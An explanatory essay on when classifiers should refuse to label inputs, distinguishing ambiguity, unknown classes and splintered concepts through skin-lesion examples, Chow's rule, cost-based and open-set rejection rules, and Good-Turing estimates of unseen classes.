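# When an AI system should refuse to classify because its concepts do not fit

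## Three reasons to refuse a label

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that puts each input into one category from a fixed list, called the *label set*. Classifiers separate spam from ordinary mail, read handwritten digits and suggest diagnoses from medical images. A classifier must give every input one of the listed labels, even an input its designers never thought of, unless it can also output "no label". Giving that output is *refusal*, which the research literature also calls rejection or abstention.

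Anyone adding refusal to a classifier needs to distinguish three problems. The input may be too poor to show which label is right, it may fit none of the labels, or a label that was clear in the training examples may no longer have a single meaning. These problems look much the same from the outside, because each produces a wrong or arbitrary label, but they need different remedies.

### From scores to a forced answer

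A classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. In the usual design a neural network, which is a large adjustable mathematical function, turns the input into a set of internal measurements called features, and then turns the features into one score per label. Training adjusts the network until the correct label tends to get the highest score. A last step, the softmax function, converts the scores into probabilities. If zₖ is the score of label k, its probability is

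pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over every label in the set. The probabilities therefore add up to one, whatever the input was, and the program outputs the label with the largest.

If two labels score 5 and 2, the formula gives them probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Scores of −5 and −8 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters. A label can therefore get 95% when the input fits both labels badly but fits that one slightly less badly. The 95% is the probability of that label *given that one of the two is right*, and the calculation does not check whether either is.

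Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, makes the same criticism of an older method, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. The vote shares also add up to one, so none can go to a class outside the list. His example is a broken symbol in a Greek chant book from 1847. A character-recognition program that processes the fragments one at a time has to label each as a whole character.

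Dalitz objects to the obvious fix, an extra label for "other", because nobody can estimate from the training data what "other" looks like. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the fix on a small scale by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They explain that training a network only to separate cats from dogs doesn't reward it for learning what separates animals from aircraft, so it may label an aeroplane "cat" with high confidence.

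### One classifier, three lesions

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to label close-up photographs of spots on the skin as *benign mole* or *melanoma*. Both are growths of the skin's pigment cells, but only melanoma is malignant. The training photographs all came from adults, and pathologists labeled them after examining tissue under a microscope. Moles and melanomas are the *known classes*, meaning the categories in the training data.

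The first patient has an ordinary mole, but the photograph is out of focus. The blur hides the border and colouring that would distinguish a mole from a melanoma, and the program returns 55% mole, 45% melanoma. This is *ambiguity*, where the input belongs to a known class but the evidence does not settle which. A sharper photograph or a biopsy resolves it, but more training photographs may not. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives two reasons why extra training data can fail to help, and counts both as ambiguity. The classes may overlap because the input lacks the feature that would separate them, as it does here. Or the chosen type of model may be too simple to draw the true boundary, in which case the designer needs a better model.

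The second patient has Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer that is neither a mole nor a melanoma, so both labels would be wrong however sharp the photograph. This is *novelty*, where the input belongs to an *unknown class*, one that is absent from the training data but appears when the system is in use. The system lacks the right label, and until someone adds it, the case needs a person who can recognize the disease.

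Skin clinics regularly see patients whose conditions are too rare to train a classifier on. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of remote consultations in which the 26 most common conditions made up around 80% of cases and hundreds of rarer ones made up the rest. In the part of the collection the study used, 199 conditions had fewer than 100 cases each, and some had only one.

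*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports how classifiers handled such cases in a 2019 contest run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. The organisers gave the teams 25,331 training images of eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions, and the teams knew that images outside the eight diagnoses belonged in a ninth category, "not trained". On average, the 25 best algorithms put 11% of these images in that category, no better than guessing among the nine, and labelled 47% as cancers. The most common wrong label was basal cell carcinoma, probably because it is pink, as are most of the scars and rashes. On a sample of the test images, dermatologists correctly identified 26% of the "not trained" images, compared with 6% for the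 algorithms.

*Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports a later test on the same images, but with every image from an unknown class removed, which cut the total from 8,238 to 6,191. In deployment, nobody filters out such images. esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* describes a test in which one skin-cancer model did not list Merkel cell carcinoma among its top five suggestions for any of 28 images of the disease, possibly because nobody had trained the model on it.

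The third patient is a child with a growth that a pathologist, looking at the cells alone, would call melanoma. In the adults in the training set, tumours called melanoma had malignant-looking cells and tended to spread and kill. The child's tumour also has malignant-looking cells, but it will probably do no harm. "Melanoma" has become a *splintered concept*, one whose usual signs occurred together in training but occur separately in new conditions, so that it no longer has one clear application.

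*Conceptual Evolution and Current Approach to Spitz Tumors* (Urso, De Giorgi and Massi, 2022) describes how pathologists in the first half of the twentieth century noticed that some childhood melanomas seldom spread, though they looked the same as adult melanomas under the microscope. Pathologists first called these tumours juvenile melanomas, then reclassified them as benign moles and renamed them, eventually after the pathologist Sophie Spitz. But some tumours that looked like Spitz moles did reach the lymph nodes, and pathologists disagreed over whether to add an intermediate category or to insist that every case was either benign or malignant and look for better criteria.

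Even complete knowledge of the child's cells and the tumour's future would not settle whether to write "melanoma", because the two signs never conflicted in the training data. Someone has to decide what the label is for. The tumour's behaviour should count if the label is used to select patients for extensive surgery and drugs, while the cells should count if it is meant to reproduce a pathologist's reading of the tissue.

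Two physicians, Adewole Adamson and H. Gilbert Welch, saw the same split in cancer diagnosis generally. In a commentary quoted by Healthcare IT News, they contrast the clinician's definition of cancer, a tumour that will cause symptoms and death if untreated, with the pathologist's, which is based on how cells and tissue look at one moment. An algorithm trained on pathologists' labels learns the pathologist's definition. Their remedy, also described in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, is to have a panel of pathologists label each training biopsy and to add a third label for those on which they disagree. This would help, but the third label would combine two kinds of disagreement. Pathologists may disagree because the specimen is poor, which is ambiguity, or because they mean different things by "cancer", which a better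 specimen would not resolve.

The child's tumour differs from an unknown class such as Merkel cell carcinoma, which falls outside "melanoma" without anyone having to rethink what the word means. Half of the old meaning applies to the child's tumour, and people who agreed on every fact still disagreed on the name. There is some support for treating it as another unknown class, since Urso and colleagues favour making Spitz tumours a distinct group with benign and malignant members, and the World Health Organization's classification now does so. But that grouping was the outcome of a decision that took decades.

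Even after a new category is added, the features that define a concept may not occur together. *Molecular Diagnosis of Melanocytic Neoplasia* (Plotzke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides melanocytic growths into three categories: nevus (a mole), melanocytoma (benign to intermediate risk) and melanoma. Harmless melanocytomas can leave microscopic deposits in nearby lymph nodes and go no further, which pathologists call "benign metastasis", so spread to the lymph nodes does not by itself establish malignancy. A doctor who mistakes such a deposit for metastatic melanoma may prescribe immunotherapy, whose side effects can be permanent or fatal.

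### How the literature came to separate them

The oldest of the three reasons is doubt between known classes. According to Dalitz, C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of refusal assumed that the designer knows every class and all the probabilities. Doubt is then the only possible reason to refuse, and Chow's rule refuses when no class is probable enough. Dubuisson and Masson dropped the assumption in 1993. They named Chow's kind of refusal ambiguity rejection and added distance rejection, for an input so far from all the training examples that it probably belongs to none of their classes. Later authors called the second kind novelty detection. Work on open-set recognition then made unknown classes part of the task, so that a system has to label the known classes correctly and reject the rest.

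Hendrickx and colleagues still organise the subject around ambiguity and novelty, and so does *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). The child's tumour does not clearly fit under either heading. The idea that the concepts themselves can fail to fit comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Stuart Armstrong introduced the term *model splintering* in that field for concepts that work in one description of the world but break down in the move to another. The organisers of the skin-lesion contest kept cases of this kind out of the data by excluding borderline growths of the pigment cells.

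Even the older distinction, between doubt about which label applies and doubt about whether any does, is easy to lose in practice. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the classifier's own uncertainty as the warning sign, so they treat the first kind of doubt as the second. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many of which show several of the listed objects at once. Classifiers have good reason to be unsure about those pictures, since more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used that uncertainty to tell them from pictures of unknown classes, it scored only about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

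### A new disease or a new camera

Inputs can also look unfamiliar when nothing is wrong with the labels. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate the difference with a classifier for dogs and cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background looks unlike the training pictures, but "dog" is still the right answer. A fox may look much more like those pictures, and there is no right answer to give. In their terms the dog is a case of covariate shift, where the inputs change and the relation between input and label stays the same; the fox is a case of semantic shift. (They also call the latter "concept shift", by which they mean the arrival of new classes and not a splintered concept.)

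A known skin condition can look unfamiliar to a classifier because the image comes from a new camera or a different clinic, or because the case itself is unusual. Such changes can make the classifier less accurate. *Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence* took networks trained on the 2019 contest's training images and tested them on 26,591 images from a new dataset. The networks did worse on moles, melanomas and one other diagnosis, and they misclassified 31.1% of the melanomas in a simulation of melanoma diagnosis. In the contest itself, the best algorithms recognised 83% of pigmented moles but only 35% of unpigmented ones.

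The existing labels still apply, though, when a mole is pale or a melanoma is photographed with a new camera. A classifier that refused every picture from a clinic's new camera would be useless to that clinic. Usually the better response is to make the program work under the new conditions, for instance by training it on more varied pictures. Li and colleagues argue that this aim can conflict with detecting outlying images. When they trained a network to be unsure about a set of such images, a common way to improve detection, its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. Refusal makes sense if the new camera loses the detail needed to tell the two labels apart, but then the problem is that the picture is ambiguous, and the remedy is to take a better one.

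A test of refusal should therefore keep the two kinds of change apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Varshney, 2021) does this, with one trial on images from different collection protocols and another on unknown diseases. Guha Roy and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks test whether a detector can recognize images from a different dataset, which is easier than recognizing an unfamiliar disease in photographs of the same kind. A detector could do well on such a benchmark by detecting differences between cameras.

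The child's tumour complicates this division. A designer might reasonably treat the move from adult patients to children as a change of conditions, since the camera and the two labels stay the same, and add children's photographs to the training set. To label those photographs, a pathologist will have to choose whether to go by the cells or by the course of the disease.

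## Deciding when refusal costs less than an answer

When the classifier refuses to label a photograph, a doctor has to look at it and the patient waits for a result, even though the classifier would have labelled some of these photographs correctly. For each input, the designer has to compare the expected loss from the best available label with the loss from giving none. If every input belongs to a known class, this comparison gives a simple rule, which Chow derived. If some inputs may belong to unknown classes, the comparison needs another term, which depends on quantities an ordinary classifier does not calculate.

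### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a refusal costs c. Let p be the probability of the most probable class for a particular input. Giving that label costs 1 − p on average, because the label is wrong with that probability. Refusing costs c whatever the true class is. The system should therefore refuse when 1 − p is greater than c, or

p < 1 − c.

If a refusal costs a tenth as much as an error, refusing has the lower expected cost whenever the system's best label has a probability below 90%. Choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each input also minimizes the total, because the decision on one input doesn't change the cost of any other. With two classes, the more probable one is right at least half the time, so refusing is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. With ten classes, the limit is nine tenths.

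The rule does not depend on how the rest of the probability is spread among the other classes. Some designers measure doubt by entropy, which reflects that spread, but *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that when all errors cost the same, the right quantity is the probability of error. For example, an input with probabilities of 60% and 40% has lower entropy than one with 60% and four further classes at 10% each. The best label is wrong 40% of the time in both cases, so the system should treat them alike.

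Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows how to calculate the error rate from the refusal rate. Suppose the designer lowers c from 0.10 to 0.09, and the system refuses another 2% of inputs. Each of those inputs had a 9% to 10% chance of a wrong label, so the error rate falls by about 0.19 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without labelled test examples, if the probabilities are correct.

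### When some errors cost more

In the skin clinic, a missed melanoma is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose that labelling a melanoma "mole" costs 100, labelling a mole "melanoma" costs 10, and refusing costs 4. If m is the probability of melanoma, the three options have these expected costs:

- "mole" costs 100m;
- "melanoma" costs 10(1 − m);
- refusal costs 4.

Answering "mole" has a lower expected cost than refusing when m is below 0.04, and answering "melanoma" does when m is above 0.60. Between these values, the system should refuse. The *conditional risk* is the expected cost of the best available label, here the lower of the two labelling costs, assuming that the photograph belongs to a known class. Chow's rule is to refuse when the conditional risk exceeds the cost of refusing.

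A single cut-off on confidence can't reproduce these decisions. At m = 0.05, the classifier is 95% confident of a mole, but the system should refuse because that label would cost more on average (5) than a refusal. At m = 0.65, the classifier is only 65% confident of a melanoma, but the system should answer because the average cost falls to 3.5, which is less than that of a refusal. The out-of-focus mole has a 45% probability of melanoma, so the average cost would be 45 for "mole" and 5.5 for "melanoma", and the system should refuse. If refusals cost 6, the system should call it a melanoma, even though "mole" is the more probable label.

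Without the option of refusing, the designer would switch from "mole" to "melanoma" at m = 1/11, where both labels have an expected cost of about 9.1. No photograph has a higher conditional risk than that, so refusing is never worthwhile in this clinic if it costs more than 9.1.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, tested seven sets of costs on a small neural network that predicted diabetes, using data on 768 women of Pima heritage. The calculation also included the benefit of a correct answer, which is lost when the system refuses. In four of the sets, a missed case cost 50, a false alarm 25 and a refusal 12.5, and refusal was never worthwhile. When the two errors cost twice as much, refusal was worthwhile for a narrow band of scores, from 0.20 to 0.25. When they cost eight times the original amount, the band ran from 0.10 to 0.90, and the system refused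 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without. Refusal improved the overall payoff in all three sets where it was worthwhile, although Tortorella had only about 154 women for setting the thresholds and testing the result. A clinic might still not want a system that refuses most cases, even if the costs justify every refusal.

### Fixing the coverage or the error instead

Many designers can't say how bad a refusal is compared with an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the two may be measured in different units. A clinic may find it easier to say how many photographs its dermatologists can review in a day, or how much harm from wrong labels it will accept.

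The first of these fixes the *coverage*, the share of known-class inputs that receive a label, and minimizes the average cost of errors among the labelled inputs. The alternative fixes that average cost and maximizes coverage. Franc and his co-authors proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, a threshold on the conditional risk. The reason is easiest to see when coverage is fixed. If a system labels one photograph and refuses another, equally common one with a lower conditional risk, swapping the two decisions leaves the coverage unchanged and reduces the cost of errors. The best system therefore labels everything below some level of risk and refuses everything above it.

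Suppose the clinic's photographs fall into five groups of equal size, with conditional risks of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9. If the penalty for a refusal is 4, the system labels the three safest groups, for a coverage of 60% and an average risk of 1 among the labelled photographs. If the clinic requires 80% coverage instead, the system must also label the group at 5, and the average risk rises to 2. The system labels the same four groups if the clinic sets no target for coverage but accepts an average risk of up to 2. It can label photographs with a risk of 5 because the limit applies to the average, which the safer groups bring down to 2.

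A fixed coverage still implies a price. By insisting on 80%, the clinic has behaved as if a refusal cost somewhere between 5 and 9, and it may be worth asking the staff whether they agree. (For a coverage of 70%, the system would have to label half the group at 5, chosen by lot. Ties like this are rare when the risk varies continuously.)

Fixing the refusal rate takes data that Chow's rule doesn't need. Chow's rule uses the known cost of a refusal as its threshold. In *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019) point out that a limit on the refusal rate leaves the designer to estimate the threshold. They credit Chow with a fixed-rate version as early as 1957. Their own method estimates the threshold from unlabelled inputs, since counting refusals doesn't require the right answers. But the estimate holds only while the mix of inputs stays the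 same. If harder cases start to arrive, a system with the old threshold will refuse more often than planned, and one that adjusts its threshold to keep coverage constant will make more mistakes.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes how Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the fixed-error version to deep networks in 2017. They used the highest softmax probability as the score and chose a threshold that guaranteed a given error rate with high probability. Such a guarantee applies only to new inputs drawn from the same source as the examples used to set the threshold, so it does not cover unknown classes.

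A classifier can also meet an overall error limit while failing on one class. If 2% of photographs show melanomas, a classifier that labels everything "mole" is wrong only 2% of the time but misses every melanoma. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) describes a method that sets a separate error limit for each of two classes and refuses as seldom as those limits allow. The method learns one region of inputs for each class. If the limit on missed melanomas is 5%, the melanoma region must contain at least 95% of melanomas, and the mole region works the same way. The system labels an input that lies in only one region and refuses if it lies in both.

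Limited training data makes such a system refuse more often than it ideally would. Kalan and colleagues show that this excess shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, and that no method can do much better in the worst case, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Their method gives inputs outside both regions one of the two labels by convention. That is harmless if every photograph shows a mole or a melanoma, as the method assumes, but a photograph of an unfamiliar disease might well look like neither.

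### What wrong probabilities do to the rule

Chow's proof assumes exact probabilities, but a trained classifier only estimates them. In the clinic, the estimates need to be most accurate near the lower threshold, where photographs almost certainly show moles. If the classifier reports a 3% probability of melanoma for photographs when the true probability is 6%, the system labels them "mole" at an average cost of 6, when refusing would have cost 4. Near the upper threshold, the same three-point error changes the average cost of answering "melanoma" by only 0.3.

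Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that a single threshold cannot prevent some errors. In their example, the classifier overestimates the probability of class A and underestimates that of class B where the two classes overlap. With one threshold, the system labels some inputs as A that it should refuse, and refuses some that it should label as B. Raising the threshold reduces the first mistake but increases the second, and lowering it does the opposite. The remedy is to set a higher threshold for A than for B.

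Franc, Prusa and Voracek's analysis helps explain which errors in a classifier's confidence scores matter. When the designer fixes the coverage or the average error, the scores only need to put inputs in the same order as their true conditional risk. If the scores exaggerate confidence but keep that order, a threshold set from data corrects for the exaggeration. Chow's rule with a stated refusal cost does not correct for it, because the rule compares the risk itself with the cost. The distortion in Fumera and colleagues' example damages all three versions because it changes the order, making doubtful A's look safer than clearer B's.

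Fumera and colleagues proved that for any refusal rate there are separate thresholds that do at least as well as a single one. This is a modest guarantee, since the separate thresholds can all be set to the same value. They also tested separate thresholds on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, where two classifiers assigned pixels to five types of land, such as potatoes or bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy for both classifiers at refusal rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels that they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

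A more basic objection is that the classifier's confidence may be the wrong basis for refusing. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports a 2016 argument that refusing based on confidence is generally not optimal unless the classifier gives the best possible labels. Researchers who accept this argument train a separate function to decide when to refuse. Franc, Prusa and Voracek show that, for any classifier, the best policy is to refuse when the true expected loss from its label exceeds a threshold. The two findings are compatible because a poor classifier's confidence may be a bad guide to that loss, and a separate function may estimate it better.

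### Adding unknown classes

So far every input has belonged to a known class, but the patient's Merkel cell carcinoma does not, and better probabilities for "mole" and "melanoma" will not help. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) works out the best rule when some inputs come from unknown classes. Like Chow's rule, it follows from comparing two losses for each input.

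Let π be the unknown share, the proportion of all inputs that belong to unknown classes. For a particular input x, let f(x) be its probability among inputs from known classes and h(x) its probability among inputs from unknown ones. (For continuous measurements these are probability densities.) Let r be the conditional risk. Three more costs complete the description:

- K is the cost of refusing an input from a known class;
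- U is the cost of labelling an input from an unknown class;
- V is the cost of refusing an input from an unknown class, which must be less than U.

An input like x can arise in two ways. It comes from a known class with weight (1 − π)f(x), in which case the best label costs r and refusal costs K. It comes from an unknown class with weight πh(x), in which case any label costs U and refusal costs V. The weighted costs of the two decisions are therefore

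label: (1 − π) f(x) r + π h(x) U

refuse: (1 − π) f(x) K + π h(x) V.

Refusing is better when the upper line is larger than the lower one. Moving everything to one side gives

(1 − π) f(x) (r − K) + π h(x) (U − V) > 0,

and dividing by (1 − π) f(x) gives the rule:

**r + (U − V) × π/(1 − π) × g > K, where g = h(x)/f(x).**

The quantity g is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the input is among unknown classes than among known ones. If g is 5, photographs like this one are five times as common among unknown diseases as among moles and melanomas. An input that could never come from a known class has an infinite ratio, and the system always refuses it. If there are no unknown classes, π is zero and the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule.

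The two terms add up, so moderate doubt of both kinds can justify a refusal when neither would do so alone. To continue the example, take a photograph with a 0.01 probability of melanoma. Its conditional risk is 1, far below the refusal cost of 4, so Chow's rule would label it "mole". Now suppose that labelling an unknown disease costs 100 and refusing one costs 4, the same as refusing a mole or melanoma. If 1% of photographs show unknown diseases, the system should refuse when

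1 + 96 × (0.01/0.99) × g > 4,

which happens once g passes about 3.1. If only 0.1% of photographs show unknown diseases, g has to reach about 31. The table gives the same calculation for other photographs, with an added column for a clinic where a quarter of cases are unknown, roughly the proportion in the test images of the 2019 skin-lesion contest.

| Probability of melanoma | Best known label | Conditional risk | Refuse above this ratio if 0.1% are unknown | If 1% are unknown | If 25% are unknown |
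|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | mole | 0.1 | 41 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | mole | 1 | 31 | 3.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | mole | 3 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | melanoma | 0.5 | 36 | 3.6 | 0.11 |

If a quarter of cases belong to unknown classes, the system should refuse to classify the photograph in the second row unless it is at least about eleven times as probable among known classes as among unknown ones. The system may therefore be right to label a photograph in one clinic and refuse the same photograph in another, where more cases are unknown. The designer has to estimate the share of unknown cases, but can't do so from the training data, which contain no unknown classes.

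All three thresholds in a row correspond to the same probability that the disease is unknown, which is about 3% for the photograph with a conditional risk of 1. A rarer kind of problem needs stronger evidence to reach that probability. At these costs, the system should refuse even when it is 97% likely that the photograph shows a mole or a melanoma.

U is a single number, so the theorem assumes that every wrong label on an unknown disease is equally harmful. But calling Merkel cell carcinoma "melanoma" would at least lead to a biopsy, while calling it "mole" might send the patient home. If the harms differ, the designer has to work out the total harm for each label separately, and the best label may depend on the chance that the disease is unknown. K and V depend on what happens after a refusal, including how often the dermatologist who takes over gets the diagnosis right.

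### Why one score is not enough

The designer can again replace the costs with limits. Franc, Prusa and Paplham combine a minimum coverage with either a maximum *miss rate*, the share of unknown-class inputs that wrongly receive a known label, or a maximum proportion of labelled inputs that come from unknown classes. In both cases, the best rule still adds the conditional risk to a multiple of the likelihood ratio and refuses when the sum exceeds a threshold. Only the multiple and the threshold change. The advantage of limiting the miss rate is that the designer doesn't need to know what share of all inputs come from unknown classes.

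Their synthetic example shows what goes wrong when a system uses only one of the two scores. Inputs are single numbers. Three known classes form overlapping bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the unknown class forms a narrow curve also centred on 3. The unknown inputs therefore fall where the classifier is quite sure of its label. The task is to label at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones.

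A system that uses the conditional risk alone can't meet both limits at any threshold, because it labels exactly the region where the unknown inputs lie. The likelihood ratio alone can meet both, but 15.7% of its labels on known inputs are wrong because it doesn't account for the overlap between known classes. Combining the two scores with the best weight lowers that error rate to 13.3%.

These figures assume that the designer knows every distribution. On real images, Franc and colleagues had to substitute practical scores for both quantities, and the gain was small. In one test, with ten known classes of small photographs and 80% coverage, the error rate among labelled known images fell from 0.676% with confidence alone to 0.652% with the best combination, or about two fewer errors per 10,000 labels. The classifier was already very accurate on the inputs it kept, so there was little to improve.

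*SCOD*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024), reached the same two-part rule for a slightly different goal, in which the designer fixes the coverage and minimises a weighted sum of errors and misses. It also proved that no method can reliably learn the best rule from known-class examples alone unless it makes some assumption about the data.

### How confidence can point the wrong way

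Many systems rely on unknown inputs producing low confidence. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived the same two-part rule in different notation and proved that relying on low confidence can fail completely.

Their example has several classes, one of which is missing from the training data. Suppose there are ten, so that nine are known, and suppose the nine known classes are equally probable for every input. Let u be the probability that an input belongs to the missing class. Each known class then has a true probability of (1 − u)/9. A classifier trained on the nine known classes has to make its probabilities add up to one, so it divides each by their total, 1 − u, and gets

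[(1 − u)/9] / (1 − u) = 1/9.

The unknown probability, u, cancels out, so the classifier's confidence is 11.1% whether u is 1% or 99%. The system therefore labels everything at a confidence threshold of 10% and refuses everything at 12%.

No confidence threshold is therefore safe. If the threshold is at or below 1/9 and almost every input belongs to the missing class, the system labels every input when it should refuse them. If the threshold is above 1/9 and almost no inputs belong to the missing class, the system refuses every input when it should label them. (The published proof swaps "accept" and "reject" in both cases, but the system's decisions are still wrong after this is corrected.) The decisions can be arbitrarily bad in this sense, but this is a worst-case result. The proof sets the share of inputs from the missing class after the designer has chosen the threshold, and equal probabilities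 for all nine classes are an extreme case.

Narasimhan and colleagues also prove a stranger result, that the best rule can mean refusing *because* confidence is high. Let b be the true probability of the best known class. The classifier's confidence is b/(1 − u), for the reason given above. The best rule is to refuse when u exceeds some threshold t, which is the same as saying that 1/(1 − u) exceeds 1/(1 − t). Multiplying both sides by b turns this into

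refuse when confidence > b/(1 − t).

For example, suppose a classifier labels photographs as dogs or cats, but half of all the photographs show foxes. If labelling a fox is as bad as refusing to label a dog or cat, the threshold t is one half.

| True probabilities | Confidence of the dog-and-cat classifier | Confidence above which to refuse | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog 0.60, cat 0.30, fox 0.10 | 67% | 120% (impossible) | label |
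| dog 0.38, cat 0.02, fox 0.60 | 95% | 76% | refuse |
| dog 0.20, cat 0.20, fox 0.60 | 50% | 40% | refuse |

The photograph in the middle row probably shows a fox. The classifier's 95% confidence that it shows a dog assumes that it doesn't show a fox. The system should therefore refuse to classify this photograph, even though it should label the one with 67% confidence.

The lemma assumes that exactly one class is missing and that mistakes between known classes don't count, so the only aim is to separate known inputs from unknown ones. The confidence level that triggers refusal also varies from input to input, because it depends on b. In the table, the system should refuse at 50% as well as at 95%. The result therefore doesn't support a rule of refusing whenever the classifier is confident. Nobody could apply it directly either, because calculating b requires the probability of the missing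 class.

A classifier can also be very confident about an input that is far from every known class. Suppose two known classes form bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 0 is ordinary, but it gets only 50% confidence because it is equally close to both centres. An input at 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearest centre, but it gets more than 99.9999% because it is much closer to that centre than to the other. Narasimhan and colleagues use a similar picture to show that a system relying on confidence would treat the inputs near 0 as the outliers. They add that the highest raw score and the gap between the two highest probabilities can also fail, because neither contains any information about the unknown classes.

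A classifier's confidence often carries some information about unknown classes, but how much depends on the data, so a designer can't count on it. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network on small photographs in 100 categories and measured how well its confidence separated those photographs from other kinds of image, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63 against photographs of house numbers and 0.49 against one set of scenes. In Franc, Prusa and Paplham's experiments, confidence scored between 0.87 and 0.90 when the known classes were ten categories of small photographs, and between 0.94 and 0.99 when they were the ten handwritten digits.

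The two-part rule uses the right two quantities, but a poor estimate of the likelihood ratio can also make it do worse than confidence alone. Narasimhan and colleagues combined confidence with existing scores for unfamiliar inputs, using those scores as rough estimates of the ratio. They measured the average cost across all refusal rates, giving missed unknowns three times the weight of errors on known classes. One combination reduced the cost on the house numbers from 0.318 for confidence alone to 0.204, but raised it on images of textures from 0.350 to 0.461. With ImageNet as the known data, a combination that used a different score did worse than confidence alone on all eight sets of unknown images.

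The calculation has no term for a splintered concept. Every cost in it compares the label given with the correct one, and people disagree about which label is correct for the child's tumour. Suppose the tumour has a 0.90 probability of being a melanoma if melanoma is defined by how the cells look, and a 0.05 probability if it is defined by how the tumour is expected to behave. Under the first definition, "melanoma" has an expected cost of only 1, so the system should give that label. Under the second, "mole" has an expected cost of 5 and "melanoma" 9.5, so the system should refuse. Whether to refuse therefore depends on the definition, and the calculation provides no way to choose one.

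## What has to be assumed about classes nobody has seen

The rule for refusing inputs from unknown classes depends on the share of inputs that come from those classes, π, and the distribution that describes what those inputs look like, h. Neither can be learned from examples of moles and melanomas. A clinic can often estimate π by counting cases in its records, but it has to make an assumption about h.

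### Estimating the share

When the label set is fixed and the records cover every patient, a clinic can estimate the share of patients who fit no label simply by counting them. If 300 of the last 10,000 patients had neither a mole nor a melanoma, that share is about 3%. This figure includes the chance that a patient has a disease the clinic has never seen, because such a patient also counts as "neither".

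The chance that a case falls outside the list is harder to estimate when the designer turns every diagnosis in the records into a label, because no recorded case then falls outside it. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next case is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If specialists have given precise diagnoses to 10,000 cases, and 120 of those diagnoses occur only once, the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis missing from the records is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

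I. J. Good and Alan Turing discovered the formula as codebreakers during the Second World War, according to *Finding the total number of species in a population*. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), Good applied it to samples of animals and suggested applying it to literary vocabulary too.

Suppose 10,001 cases arrive in random order. The last case has a new diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis occurs once among all 10,001. Every case is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last diagnosis is new is the expected number of once-only diagnoses divided by 10,001. The clinic has only 10,000 cases to count, but one more case changes the count by at most one. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a cautious version that adds one to both the count of once-only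 diagnoses and the number of cases, which gives 121/10,001 here and never gives zero.

With a share of 1.2% and the costs used earlier, the system should refuse to classify a photograph whose conditional risk is 1 if its likelihood ratio exceeds about 2.6.

A diagnosis with a single example is hardly a known class, however, because a classifier can't learn much from one example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to kinds with too few examples to be reliable. The share of future cases that belong to kinds seen exactly k times is estimated as (k + 1) times the number of kinds seen k + 1 times, divided by the number of recorded cases. If 45 diagnoses occur twice in the records, the diagnoses seen once account for about 90/10,000 of future cases. Adding the share for unseen diagnoses gives a 2.1% chance that the next patient has a diagnosis with at most one example.

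### When the count misleads

The argument about random order fails if future cases differ from past ones. In the training images for the 2019 skin-lesion contest, no diagnosis occurred only once, so the Good-Turing estimate from them is zero, yet about a quarter of the test images belonged to unknown classes. The organisers had chosen the training diagnoses, and the estimate works only if nobody has selected which classes the records include. Xie and colleagues give another example, in which classes that were rare or absent in the records become common later. An outbreak would cause this, as would moving the system to a children's hospital.

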